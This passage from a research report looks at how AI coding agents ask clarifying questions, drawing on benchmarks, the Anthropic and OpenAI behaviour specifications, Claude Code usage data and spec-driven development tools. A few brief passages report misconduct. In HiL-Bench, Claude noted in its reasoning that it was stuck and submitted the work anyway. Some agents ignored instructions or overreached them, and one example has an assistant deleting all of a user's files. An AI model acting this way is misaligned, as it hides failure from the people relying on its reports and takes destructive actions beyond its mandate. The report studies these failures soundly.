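They divided by the goal's length in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, so that long goals would not count for more than short ones. Before that division, and using natural logarithms, an exchange that raises the probability of the true goal from 30% to 90% earns about 1.1, and one that raises it from 3% to 90% earns about 3.4. The training gives the largest rewards for questions that correct a confident mistake. Asking nothing earns zero, as does a question that the user would answer the same way whatever the goal. A distracting exchange can earn less than zero.

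Another model simulated the users in training. If the simulated user was too helpful, a vague "can you tell me more?" would elicit the whole goal and earn a high reward. Deng and colleagues prevented this by making the simulated user stricter, so that it revealed details only in reply to a specific, relevant question.

They tested the method on τ-Bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The trained model ran alongside the agent and could ask the user a question after each of the agent's actions. Across five agents, it raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%.

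The gain is modest, and some of it may be noise, since the airline test had only 50 tasks. For the agent studied most closely, the trained questioner raised success from 15.4% to 17.8%, but success was still only 18% when the agent had the user's full intent from the start. This suggests that missing information caused few of its failures and that even perfect questions could not have helped it much. Stronger agents tended to gain more.

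The method measures information, which is only part of what makes a question worth asking. It counts each token of the written goal equally, whether a mistake about that token would waste two hours or one minute. Deng and colleagues recommend that a deployed system also weigh the expected benefit of asking against the burden on the user. Their questioner can ask only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent's first action is to delete the records.

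### People who don't know and models that are too sure

Assistance games assume that the person knows the goal, but the manager may not have decided between the two rules. If she answers at random, following her answer loses 65 minutes on average, compared with 36 if the agent guesses. The agent could help her decide by first counting the households affected and then asking, "412 households would get more than one copy. Should each get only one?" If seeing the number cut her errors from one in two to one in twenty, the average loss would fall to 11 minutes. Brooks recommended early prototypes for much the same reason.

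When the choice is hers to make, her answer decides what the agent should do, rather than just providing evidence of it. An agent that is 95% sure she misspoke may ask her to confirm, but it shouldn't overrule her. The formula could add a penalty for deciding without authority, which would apply even if the agent guessed correctly. Nobody can sensibly measure that penalty in minutes, so firms tend to handle it with rules about who signs off on what.

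The rule also works badly if the agent applies it to one question at a time. Suppose there are 30 open choices, each with a 5% chance of a wrong guess. Guessing on each choice has an expected loss of 6 minutes, which is more than the 5 minutes needed to answer a question, so the agent asks all 30 and the manager spends 150 minutes answering them. But if one 120-minute round of corrections would fix every mistake at once, guessing everything would take only about 94 minutes of corrections on average, because the chance of at least one mistake is about 79%, assuming the choices are independent. The agent would do better to ask only the few questions that matter most, such as "Is this for post or for email?", which affects several other choices.

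Deng and colleagues saw diminishing returns of this kind when they varied how many questions their model could ask. Average success rose from about 15% to over 21% with a moderate limit on questions, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra exchanges cluttered the text the agent worked from. Their simulated users also didn't get bored, but a real manager may start choosing the first answer listed by her twentieth question.

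The 70% is probably the least reliable number in the calculation, because the model has to supply it. If the model puts its confidence at 97% in cases where it is right only 70% of the time, the expected loss from acting appears to be 3.6 minutes. That is less than the 5 minutes a question takes, so the model doesn't ask, and the manager actually loses 36 minutes on average. Too little confidence does less harm, because an unnecessary question wastes at most 5 minutes of her time. When a model's confidence is doubtful, this difference favours asking, at least about the few high-stakes choices.

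A model that never thinks of the household rule is in a worse position, because it assigns no probability to what the manager wants and finds nothing to ask about. The kind of training Deng and colleagues used can help, because it checks the model's beliefs against a known goal, but an agent at work has no such check. For an irreversible action, a flat instruction to get permission is safer than a calculation that depends on the model's confidence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about rules in general. It favours judgement over rules for most purposes, but says firm rules can make sense where errors are very serious or judgement may not be robust enough.

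### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the person's deeper aims and unspoken standards, such as staying in the programming language they already use, without assuming too much about what they "really" want. It should ask when there is "genuine ambiguity".

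That instruction depends on how ambiguous the request is, but the value of a question also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that is 95% sure of the email rule could fairly say that it had found the most plausible reading. Yet if the answer would be reliable, asking is still better by the calculation, even when a mistake would waste only two hours. But Askell and colleagues warn that excessive caution has real downsides, so Claude can't treat asking as automatically safe. They also note that Claude sometimes runs in automated pipelines with no human user. An agent there may have nobody to ask, in which case it has to either proceed on a stated assumption or stop.

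OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend. A model with a record of last year's catalogue might then have one less question to ask the manager.

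In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the old. In his account, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If the instruction is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can. It should ask for clarification when needed or offer a safer alternative, and it should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

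Preparing a version for each possible answer is often a good alternative to asking, because an agent's labour is cheap. The agent could prepare one mailing list under each rule and let the manager choose, which may be easier for her than answering an abstract question. This works for one or two choices, but ten independent choices with two options each would require 1,024 lists.

Both companies warn their models against deciding for people. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI also distinguishes a prediction of what the user might eventually choose from a choice the user has made.

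OpenAI's earlier versions dealt with consequences more directly. In September 2025 the company added principles for agents, which it summarised as acting within an agreed scope, minimising and disclosing irreversible actions, and preferring reversible ones. The version of 27 October 2025 gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask where appropriate. This is close to the calculation, since an assumption matters more when it could lead to a serious mistake.

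The 2026 revision kept the principle on side effects but moved it from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reported a Claude model's assessment that it made no practical difference. The Model Spec may now permit an agent to delete without checking when a manager tells it to, but that doesn't give the manager authority over the accounts department's records.

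The phrases "genuine ambiguity" and "as needed" leave the model to decide when to ask. Examples could clarify this, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Model Spec have obvious answers and teach the model little about hard cases. In a more useful example, an agent might be 90% sure about a change that it can undo until the printer's deadline at noon, while the manager is in a meeting until eleven.

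## How well models ask clarifying questions

A clarifying question helps only if the agent notices that the request leaves something out, asks for it in a way the person can answer, and then builds what the answer calls for. With the marketing manager's mailing list, an agent might never think of households. It might think of them but ask "how should I define uniqueness?", which she can't answer. Or it might get the answer "one per household" and still write code that treats "40 Station Road" and "40 Station Rd" as two homes. In each case some homes get two catalogues, so a test of the finished list can't show which step failed.

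### Five hundred issues with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models notice that information is missing, ask for it, and use the answer. It used SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real problem reports ("issues") from Python projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Human annotators had already judged that these reports contain enough information. A language model rewrote each report as a short summary, leaving out details such as error messages and code snippets.

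Agents attempted the issues under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user to question. The simulated user was another language model that was given the full report and told which files needed changing. When asked about anything else, it replied that it didn't have that information.

All six models fixed more issues when the instructions required them to ask questions, with gains of up to 74% over working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, reached 54%. Without that requirement, the models almost never asked, so most users in 2025 would not have seen these gains.

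A second experiment measured whether the models could tell when to ask clarifying questions. Each agent received either the full report or the summary, with instructions that mildly or strongly encouraged questions.

| Model | Encouragement | Asked despite having the full report | Didn't ask despite having only the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mild | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | strong | 3% | 18% |
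| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | mild | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | strong | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | mild | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | mild or strong | 0% | 100% |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask questions almost every time, whether or not anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at fixing issues as Claude Sonnet 4, never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better both at asking when something was missing and at not asking unnecessarily.

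When required to ask questions, the models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and then asked roughly four questions per issue, mostly about things it could not have found there. Qwen asked roughly six and obtained only slightly more information. It sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway.

Training can make models better at deciding whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. In both studies, though, the agent could see from the request that something was missing.

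### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent may not learn that couples share email addresses until it opens the customer table. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around gaps of this kind, half in software and half in database queries. Each task has three to five "blockers", which are missing values, ambiguous phrases or contradictions. For example, one query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines "quick". In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers when it could read the requests but not open the databases, and 61% when it could open them.

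The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing information if the question concerns a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that concern a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A high score therefore requires resolving most of the blockers while asking few irrelevant questions.

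Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for it. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. The other three models solved even fewer tasks when they had to ask.

The drop is so large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and because an agent had to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four independent blockers would resolve all four only 41% of the time. Ordinary requests probably include many gaps that a sensible guess would fill.

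The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's models rarely noticed a gap and proceeded confidently on a wrong assumption. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found more of the gaps in database tasks but asked broad or badly aimed questions. Claude was better at noticing gaps, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted the work anyway. An agent that does this has already seen the problem and needs to stop and tell someone.

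Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, rewarding it for each question about a blocker and penalising it for irrelevant ones. The training improved its questions and its success rate. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about when to ask.

Frontier models have improved considerably since the April paper, in which no model that had to ask for missing information scored above 58 on either Ask-F1 or tasks solved. Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the benchmark now lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32.

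In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied what agents miss when they have nobody to ask. They collected 163 bug fixes and new features from Python and Java projects and kept the original requests. They interviewed ten experienced engineers about what developers need to know before they start, and sorted the answers into six kinds of information. For each task, they used the developers' discussion and the final fix to identify the requirements missing from the request, and found between four and five on average.

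One request is to fix a program that strips spaces from tab-separated files when it should keep them. The request omits the requirement that the program still handle comma-separated files exactly as before. An agent that changes how the program handles both file types fixes the reported bug but probably introduces a new one.

Three agent programs, each paired with six models, resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A language model then read each failed run and attributed the failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. Missed requirements accounted for failures in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the pairing, and were the most common cause in most pairings. This method may overstate their importance, because a run with both a missed requirement and faulty code counts as a requirement failure. Some of what counted as requirements may also be choices the original developer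 happened to make.

The agents were best at recovering the purpose and scope of a request. They did worse on how programs exchange information, how a project organises and names its code, and what the fields in its data mean. OpenAI's Codex covered only about 42% of the unstated requirements about code organisation and about data. A colleague on the project would know most of these things, and an agent could find some of them by reading more of the code. Asking the client more questions would therefore solve only part of the problem, since a client like the marketing manager may not know how the firm's programmers name their files.

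### Which questions are worth asking

An agent that finds several gaps must choose which to ask about first. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) estimated how much each kind of missing information matters when agents fix software. They sorted the information in SWE-bench reports into six kinds and had a language model rewrite the reports with one to three kinds left out. On 700 of these reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

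They divided that loss among the kinds of information using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a joint gain among contributors. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither the error message nor the software version, 40% with only the error message, 25% with only the version and 50% with both. The error message adds 20 points if the agent gets it first and 25 if it gets it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5. The version adds 5 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, for an average of 7.5. The two values add up to the full 30-point gain.

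Six kinds of information can be arranged in 720 orders, and the researchers did not run every combination on every report. They trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of information present, then calculated the values from its predictions. The results below are shares of the total.

| Kind of information | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Error messages and other signs of the failure | 34% |
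| How to carry out the fix | 18% |
| Software versions and settings | 16% |
| Steps that reproduce the problem | 14% |
| What the program should do instead | 11% |
| Outside references | 7% |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is only a trend, and it may be specific to bug reports. An error message often points to the faulty part of the program, and an agent can often guess what the program should have done. The marketing manager has no error message, and the agent mostly needs to know how the list should treat households.

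The person also has to be able to answer the question. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig used GPT-5 to check whether the full report answered each question that models had asked about the shortened version. Questions the report answered tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as the Python version or error text, while the unanswered ones tended to be about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which hidden components run.

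They then trained a small model to ask answerable questions about the more valuable kinds of information and tested it on 250 reports. The same agent fixed the issues in every condition, so any difference came from the questions.

| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The small trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
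| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They suggest that useless exchanges clutter the text the agent works from. Deng and colleagues suggested the same when extra questions stopped helping their agents.

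*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes the opposite fault in database agents, which often stop asking questions while important ambiguities remain. Telling them to ask more is a crude fix. When agents were told to ask ten questions, about five concerned a known ambiguity, three concerned unimportant details and two were questions the user couldn't answer.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, found a similar limit in larger jobs, where agents build whole programs from a vague product request. They let one model, GLM-5.1, ask up to 8, 16 or 24 questions. As it was allowed more questions, the share of hidden requirements it uncovered rose from 58% to 71%, but the share of tests its programs passed rose from 23% to 37% and then fell to 34%.

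### One hundred paid jobs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark based on 100 software jobs that clients commissioned on Upwork, a freelancing website. Each job paid at least $4,000, and each task begins with an incomplete request for a new program. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the conversations between client and freelancer to reconstruct what the client had wanted.

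The coding agent first looks through the files it has and interviews a simulated client, which has the complete requirements but answers only what the agent asks. The agent can ask any number of questions, but once it decides to stop, it can't contact the client again.

Li and colleagues then make two copies of the agent, each with the same conversation. One copy builds the program, which must pass every acceptance test. The other answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. There are 512 questions in all, about five per job. The copies stay separate because the questions could reveal requirements that the agent had missed.

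GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of the jobs. Claude Opus 5 passed 63%, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%, and the weakest of the nine models passed 39%. With only 100 jobs, the gaps between the top three could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra helped write the tasks, tests and reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage. Two human reviewers did check that these materials agreed with each other.

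For two of the cheaper models, Li and colleagues also measured what the interview contributed.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna: jobs passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: understanding score | GLM-5.3 Flash: jobs passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request and files only | 6% | 41% | 5% | 35% |
| The same, plus an interview with the client | 49% | 72% | 39% | 73% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 93% | 71% | 96% |

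The understanding score comes from the questions, with half marks for partly correct answers. Interviewing the client closed 62% of the gap in jobs passed between the first and last rows for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Even with every requirement in writing, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25% of the jobs and GLM-5.3 Flash failed 29%, so better interviewing alone would not have made them reliable freelancers.

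The 6% probably makes working without questions look worse than it would be in ordinary use. The acceptance tests have to start each program in a particular way and read its output in a particular format. An agent that never asked about either could build a program that would have satisfied the client and still fail the tests.

Agents also stopped asking early. For the average job, the client had fully explained between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements before the agent ended the interview, depending on the model. The agents worked out some of the others from the files. None had reached a limit on questions, and they were instructed to clear up anything important, so it seems they judged that they had enough information.

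### When the client has answered

An agent can get a requirement wrong even after the client has fully explained it. Across the nine models, between 3% and 6% of the answers about fully explained requirements were wrong. Another 2% to 15% were incomplete, often because the answer gave the main rule but left out a condition or an exception.

The agent may also explain a requirement correctly but fail to implement it. For 6% to 8% of all the requirements, the copy that answered questions explained the rule correctly, but the copy that wrote the program failed the test for it. In one job, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if the historical data was malformed and return empty results if the data was valid but empty. But its program first converted whatever it received into a list, which turned an empty record of the wrong type into a valid empty list, so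 the program returned empty results instead of reporting an error.

Small losses like this add up over a job. GPT-6 Astra's programs met 88.5% of the requirements, but each job had about five, and missing one was enough to fail the job.

Li and colleagues also let agents keep asking questions while they wrote the code. The share of jobs passed fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash, even though an agent may discover a gap only once it starts work. The researchers suggest that the agents had already written code based on assumptions, and mixed up those assumptions with the new answers. Models like these two may do best if they read everything available, then ask, and only then build. Stronger models might cope better with answers that arrive late.

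ICAE-Bench gives more evidence that getting the answers is not enough. Its 480 tasks come from real open-source programs in 12 languages. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2% of the individual tests. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74% of the hidden requirements, compared with 70% for Claude, but passed slightly fewer tests. On a set of 50 tasks, Peng and colleagues gave agents every available answer at the start by adding a list of questions and answers to the vague request. Four of the six models still did worse than when they were given one coherent document.

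Examples the model could run helped far more. When Peng and colleagues gave GLM-5.1 a set of files with sample inputs and the correct outputs, the share of tests it passed rose from 37% to 62%. It could have learned the same examples by asking, and it uncovered slightly fewer hidden requirements than it had without the files. It did better because it could run the files after each change and see what it had broken. For the mailing list, a small table of customers with the right records already flagged might help the agent more than another page of explanation.

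### When Claude Code stops

The data on real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Claude sorted 500,000 completed Claude Code turns by why the agent stopped, and 500,000 interruptions by why the user stepped in. The most common reasons were as follows.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
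| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code offered a choice of approaches almost three times as often as it asked what a vague request meant. A choice is easier to answer than an open question, but the agent chooses the options. The manager can pick the household rule only if the agent listed it. Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections, and the agent could presumably have asked for some of these first.

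Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but complex tasks also involve many more decisions, so the model may be asking about a smaller share of them.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

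If so, an agent's failure to ask a question may harm an experienced user less, because she is watching and can correct the resulting mistake if it is visible. A programmer may notice that the agent is editing the wrong file, but the manager is unlikely to spot the email rule in a line of code as it scrolls past.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features affect how often it asks. The benchmarks can measure whether a question improved the result, which the usage data can't, but only because they replace the client with a model.

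### What a simulated client can't show

Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 real participants on customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, simulated users trained on real conversations made assistants look substantially worse.

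*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in which simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too poor on the hardest ones. Changing only the model that played the user moved success rates by up to nine percentage points, more than the gap between the top three models in SWE-Clar.

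Researchers' checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user altered to give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. The alteration changed the agents' scores and rankings, and none of four sets of checks detected it.

SWE-Clar's client had unusual help from a supervisor model, which read each of its 4,418 draft replies and sent 561 back for revision. More than half of those were wrong. The marketing manager has nobody to check her answers before the agent acts on them.

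The main limitation is that the simulated client already knows exactly what it wants, and a more realistic personality would not fix that. HiL-Bench accepts a gap only if it has a single correct resolution. In SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues used the final version of any requirement that the real client changed during the job. The simulated client therefore starts with decisions that the real client may have reached only after weeks of work and several conversations with the freelancer.

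A question may be useful to a real client partly because it makes her decide what she wants, as the household count could for the manager. Practitioners report that models' questions help them clarify their aims. In a benchmark, somebody has already written the answer, so the model's question can only retrieve it.

The simulated client also always has the authority to answer the agent's questions, so these benchmarks can't test whether an agent would consult someone else when needed, such as the accounts department after a manager has agreed to delete old orders.

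## Having the model draft the specification

In most of those benchmarks, the agent took the client's answers and went straight to writing code. The answers stayed in the conversation, where a colleague or a later agent would be unlikely to find them. In spec-driven development, somebody first writes a specification, and agents then work from it. An agent now usually writes the specification too.

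The practice has spread quickly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found such specifications in about 85,000 public projects on GitHub, although one app generator had produced nearly 14,000 of those. Almost all the files dated from 2025 or later. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes the specification as the only artifact developers can review before any code exists.

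### From a prompt to a task list

Three of the most widely used tools are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec. They use different commands and file names but follow roughly the same stages.

| Stage | What the agent writes | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Questions about scope, constraints and unusual cases | Describes the feature and answers |
| Requirements | Short statements of who needs what, with acceptance criteria | Corrects the draft |
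| Design | Components, data models, error handling, a testing strategy | Checks the approach and the choice of technology |
| Task list | Small pieces of work for an agent to carry out | Adds, removes or reorders tasks |
| Implementation | Code and tests | Reviews the result |

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) tells the person to write a short prompt about the "what" and "why", from which the agent "generates the full spec". The interview can come after this first draft. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes a command that makes the agent look for gaps in the draft, ask about them and update the text with the answers. According to Context7, a site that republishes the tool's documentation, the agent asks at most five questions and ranks them by impact multiplied by uncertainty. The ranking is close to the rule for when to ask a question, and the limit of five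 is there to protect the person's patience.

The tools differ most in their approval gates, the points where work stops until a person agrees to the next stage. In Kiro's standard workflow, the person approves the requirements, the design and the task list in turn. Spec Kit waits for the person to run the next command, which she can do without reading anything. OpenSpec has no gate. Its guide recommends reading the plan before the agent builds it, but OpenSpec describes its team workflow as "convention, not enforcement".

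Kiro also lets people skip the gates with *Quick Spec*. The person answers questions at the start, and the agent then writes all three documents in one pass. Kiro recommends this for rapid prototypes and for features the person already understands well. In all three tools, a person can go from an idea to a finished program by writing only a prompt and some answers.

### A draft for the mailing list

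Suppose the marketing manager gives one of these tools her eight-word request. The agent asks what the list is for and whether it may delete records. She replies that the list is for posting the Christmas catalogue, and that nothing should be deleted because accounts needs the old orders. The agent might then produce the draft below, in Kiro's "when this happens, the system shall do that" style. The right-hand column, which she would not see, shows where each line came from.

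| Line | Draft specification | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The list is for posting the Christmas catalogue. | Manager |
| 2 | Each household receives one copy. | Model, guessing from line 1 |
| 3 | WHEN two records have the same home address, THE SYSTEM SHALL treat them as one household. | Model |
| 4 | THE SYSTEM SHALL ignore capital letters and read "Rd" as "Road" when comparing addresses. | Model |
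| 5 | WHEN a household has several records, THE SYSTEM SHALL keep the one with the latest order and mark the others inactive. | Model |
| 6 | THE SYSTEM SHALL NOT delete any record. | Manager |
| 7 | Accept the result if no two active records share a home address. | Model |
| 8 | Accept the result if every home address on the old list is still on the new one. | Model |
| 9 | Store the result in the `status` column of the customer table. | Model |

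The manager supplied two of the nine lines. She might well have chosen most of the others herself, and the draft saved her from having to think about abbreviations. But when the draft is applied to the three records from the start, Maria Keller's record at Mill Lane stays active because nobody else on the list lives there. Her newer record at Station Road also stays active, and Tom's becomes inactive. Maria therefore gets two catalogues, one probably at an address she has left, and the result passes both acceptance tests. If the firm's email newsletter also skips inactive customers, Tom stops receiving that too, although the manager was asking only about post.

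Nothing in the wording of line 5 would warn her about the newsletter. She would have to know what "inactive" does elsewhere in the firm's systems and notice that it matters here.

Spec Kit partly addresses this by letting its agent mark unclear passages as needing clarification. Context7 gives a limit of three markers per draft, and the agent adds them only where it notices a doubt, so a confident guess goes unmarked and looks the same as an instruction. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* reports that one practitioner's team writes "must" in its instructions because an agent may treat "should" as optional. In the draft above, "shall" gives the model's guess about inactive records the same force as the manager's order not to delete anything.

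### Who reads the draft

Agarwal and colleagues studied how closely people's habits match what the tools prescribe. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released their own tool, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 266 public projects, each with at least ten stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and at least ten recorded changes to its specifications.

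Nearly everyone interviewed had agents draft the specifications, while they supplied the intent and reviewed the result. People wrote their own specifications mainly for the most uncertain work. Of the 13 interviewees who had not released a tool, three reviewed specifications in full, six skimmed them or read parts, and four left the review mainly to other agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed a specification together.

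OpenSpec's *Reviewing a Change* warns that an agreement with an agent "only means something if you actually read what the AI drafted", and suggests that reading it takes two minutes. That may be about right for OpenSpec, whose specifications for a change in progress had a median length of 334 words in the sample, though the plan also includes other files. Spec Kit's median was 1,286 words.

People skim these drafts partly because they are long. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025), an experienced developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes trying several of these tools. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files that she would rather have reviewed the code. It is understandable to skip a thousand words of this, but the skipped text could easily include line 5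 of the manager's draft. Nearly all the interviewees then relied on tests that agents had written, so a misunderstanding in the draft could carry through to both the code and the tests.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specifications in the sample include implementation detail, meaning they describe how to build the software as well as what it must do. They had a language model label 1,000 documents and quote a passage to support each label. Line 9 of the draft would count as implementation detail. OpenSpec and Spec Kit both tell users to put such material in a separate file.

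Some people include such detail on purpose. One interviewee's team specifies the method where it expects the agent to do badly, and another adds details of internal systems that the agent couldn't guess. But these lines make it harder for a reader like the manager to find the choices that are hers to make among those she has no opinion about.

The public projects contain little evidence that anyone checked a draft. Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and in 63% of the projects only one person had ever changed a specification. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments on particular lines. People started only 112 comment threads, in 31 of the 266 projects.

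These counts are poor measures of how much thought went into a specification. GitHub records who saved a file, so a "single author" may have dictated every line or saved an agent's draft unread. A team that argues over a draft in a meeting leaves no comments, and some projects save specifications without the review step where comments would appear. File counts are also weak evidence about people, since one busy project can hold hundreds of files and OpenSpec accounts for 78.4% of the sample. The interviews with 21 volunteers are better evidence that people skim, but they can't show how common skimming is.

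### When the program and the specification disagree

A program can stop matching its specification even if somebody read the draft carefully. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification while implementing it. In specification decay, somebody later changes the program without updating the specification.

Their example is a specification under which a user's session expires after 30 minutes. If the agent builds a program that waits 60 minutes, that is drift, and the program needs correcting. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the program, that is decay, and the specification needs correcting. The mismatch is the same in both cases. An automatic comparison can find it, but somebody who knows what the team decided has to say whether the program or the specification is wrong.

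Böckeler saw drift when she used Spec Kit. Its agent had made notes on existing parts of the program, but when it wrote the code, it treated the notes as a description of new parts and built them all again. She often saw agents ignore instructions, and sometimes saw them take one much too far, so a detailed specification gave her less control than she had expected.

Decay takes longer to show. Suppose the firm decides next spring to post a voucher to each customer by name. A programmer changes the rule so that couples get two envelopes, but doesn't update the specification. An agent that reads the specification a year later may mistake the change for a bug and restore the household rule. Implementation detail in the specification makes decay more likely, because renaming the `status` column would make line 9 false even if the list stayed the same.

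To deal with this risk, ten of the interviewees kept a "living" specification and updated it as the program changed. Six kept a separate record of each change, and three threw the specification away once the agent had finished. Throwing it away prevents decay but also loses the written intent that was meant to outlast the chat.

Böckeler describes a more radical approach that she calls spec-as-source, in which people change the program only by editing the specification, and an agent generates the code from it. But when she tried Tessl, a tool of this kind, the same specification produced different code on different runs, and she had to keep adding detail to make the results more repeatable.

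OpenSpec can check new work against its specification on request, which addresses drift. Agarwal and colleagues could not establish whether any of the tools in their sample keeps checking after the work is finished. Their data can't show how common decay is. Most specification files (81.5%) had only one recorded change, but this isn't clear evidence of neglect because many of them are records of a single change that nobody means to update. OpenSpec also archives each of these records when the work is done, and the researchers' file histories don't follow a file to its new location.

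### Whether a draft improves the work

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable. Those who hadn't released a tool reported less debugging and larger tasks that needed less supervision. But the models were improving over the same period, and the interviewees couldn't separate the two effects. One thought the improvement had "largely to do with models becoming so much better", and another preferred to prompt the agent directly.

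Vendors' success stories have the same weakness. Gupta (2026), an engineer at Microsoft, reports that specifications cut the time needed to add a new type of asset on one project from two or three weeks to a few days. The account includes no similar team that used the same agents without specifications, so it is hard to say what caused the gain.

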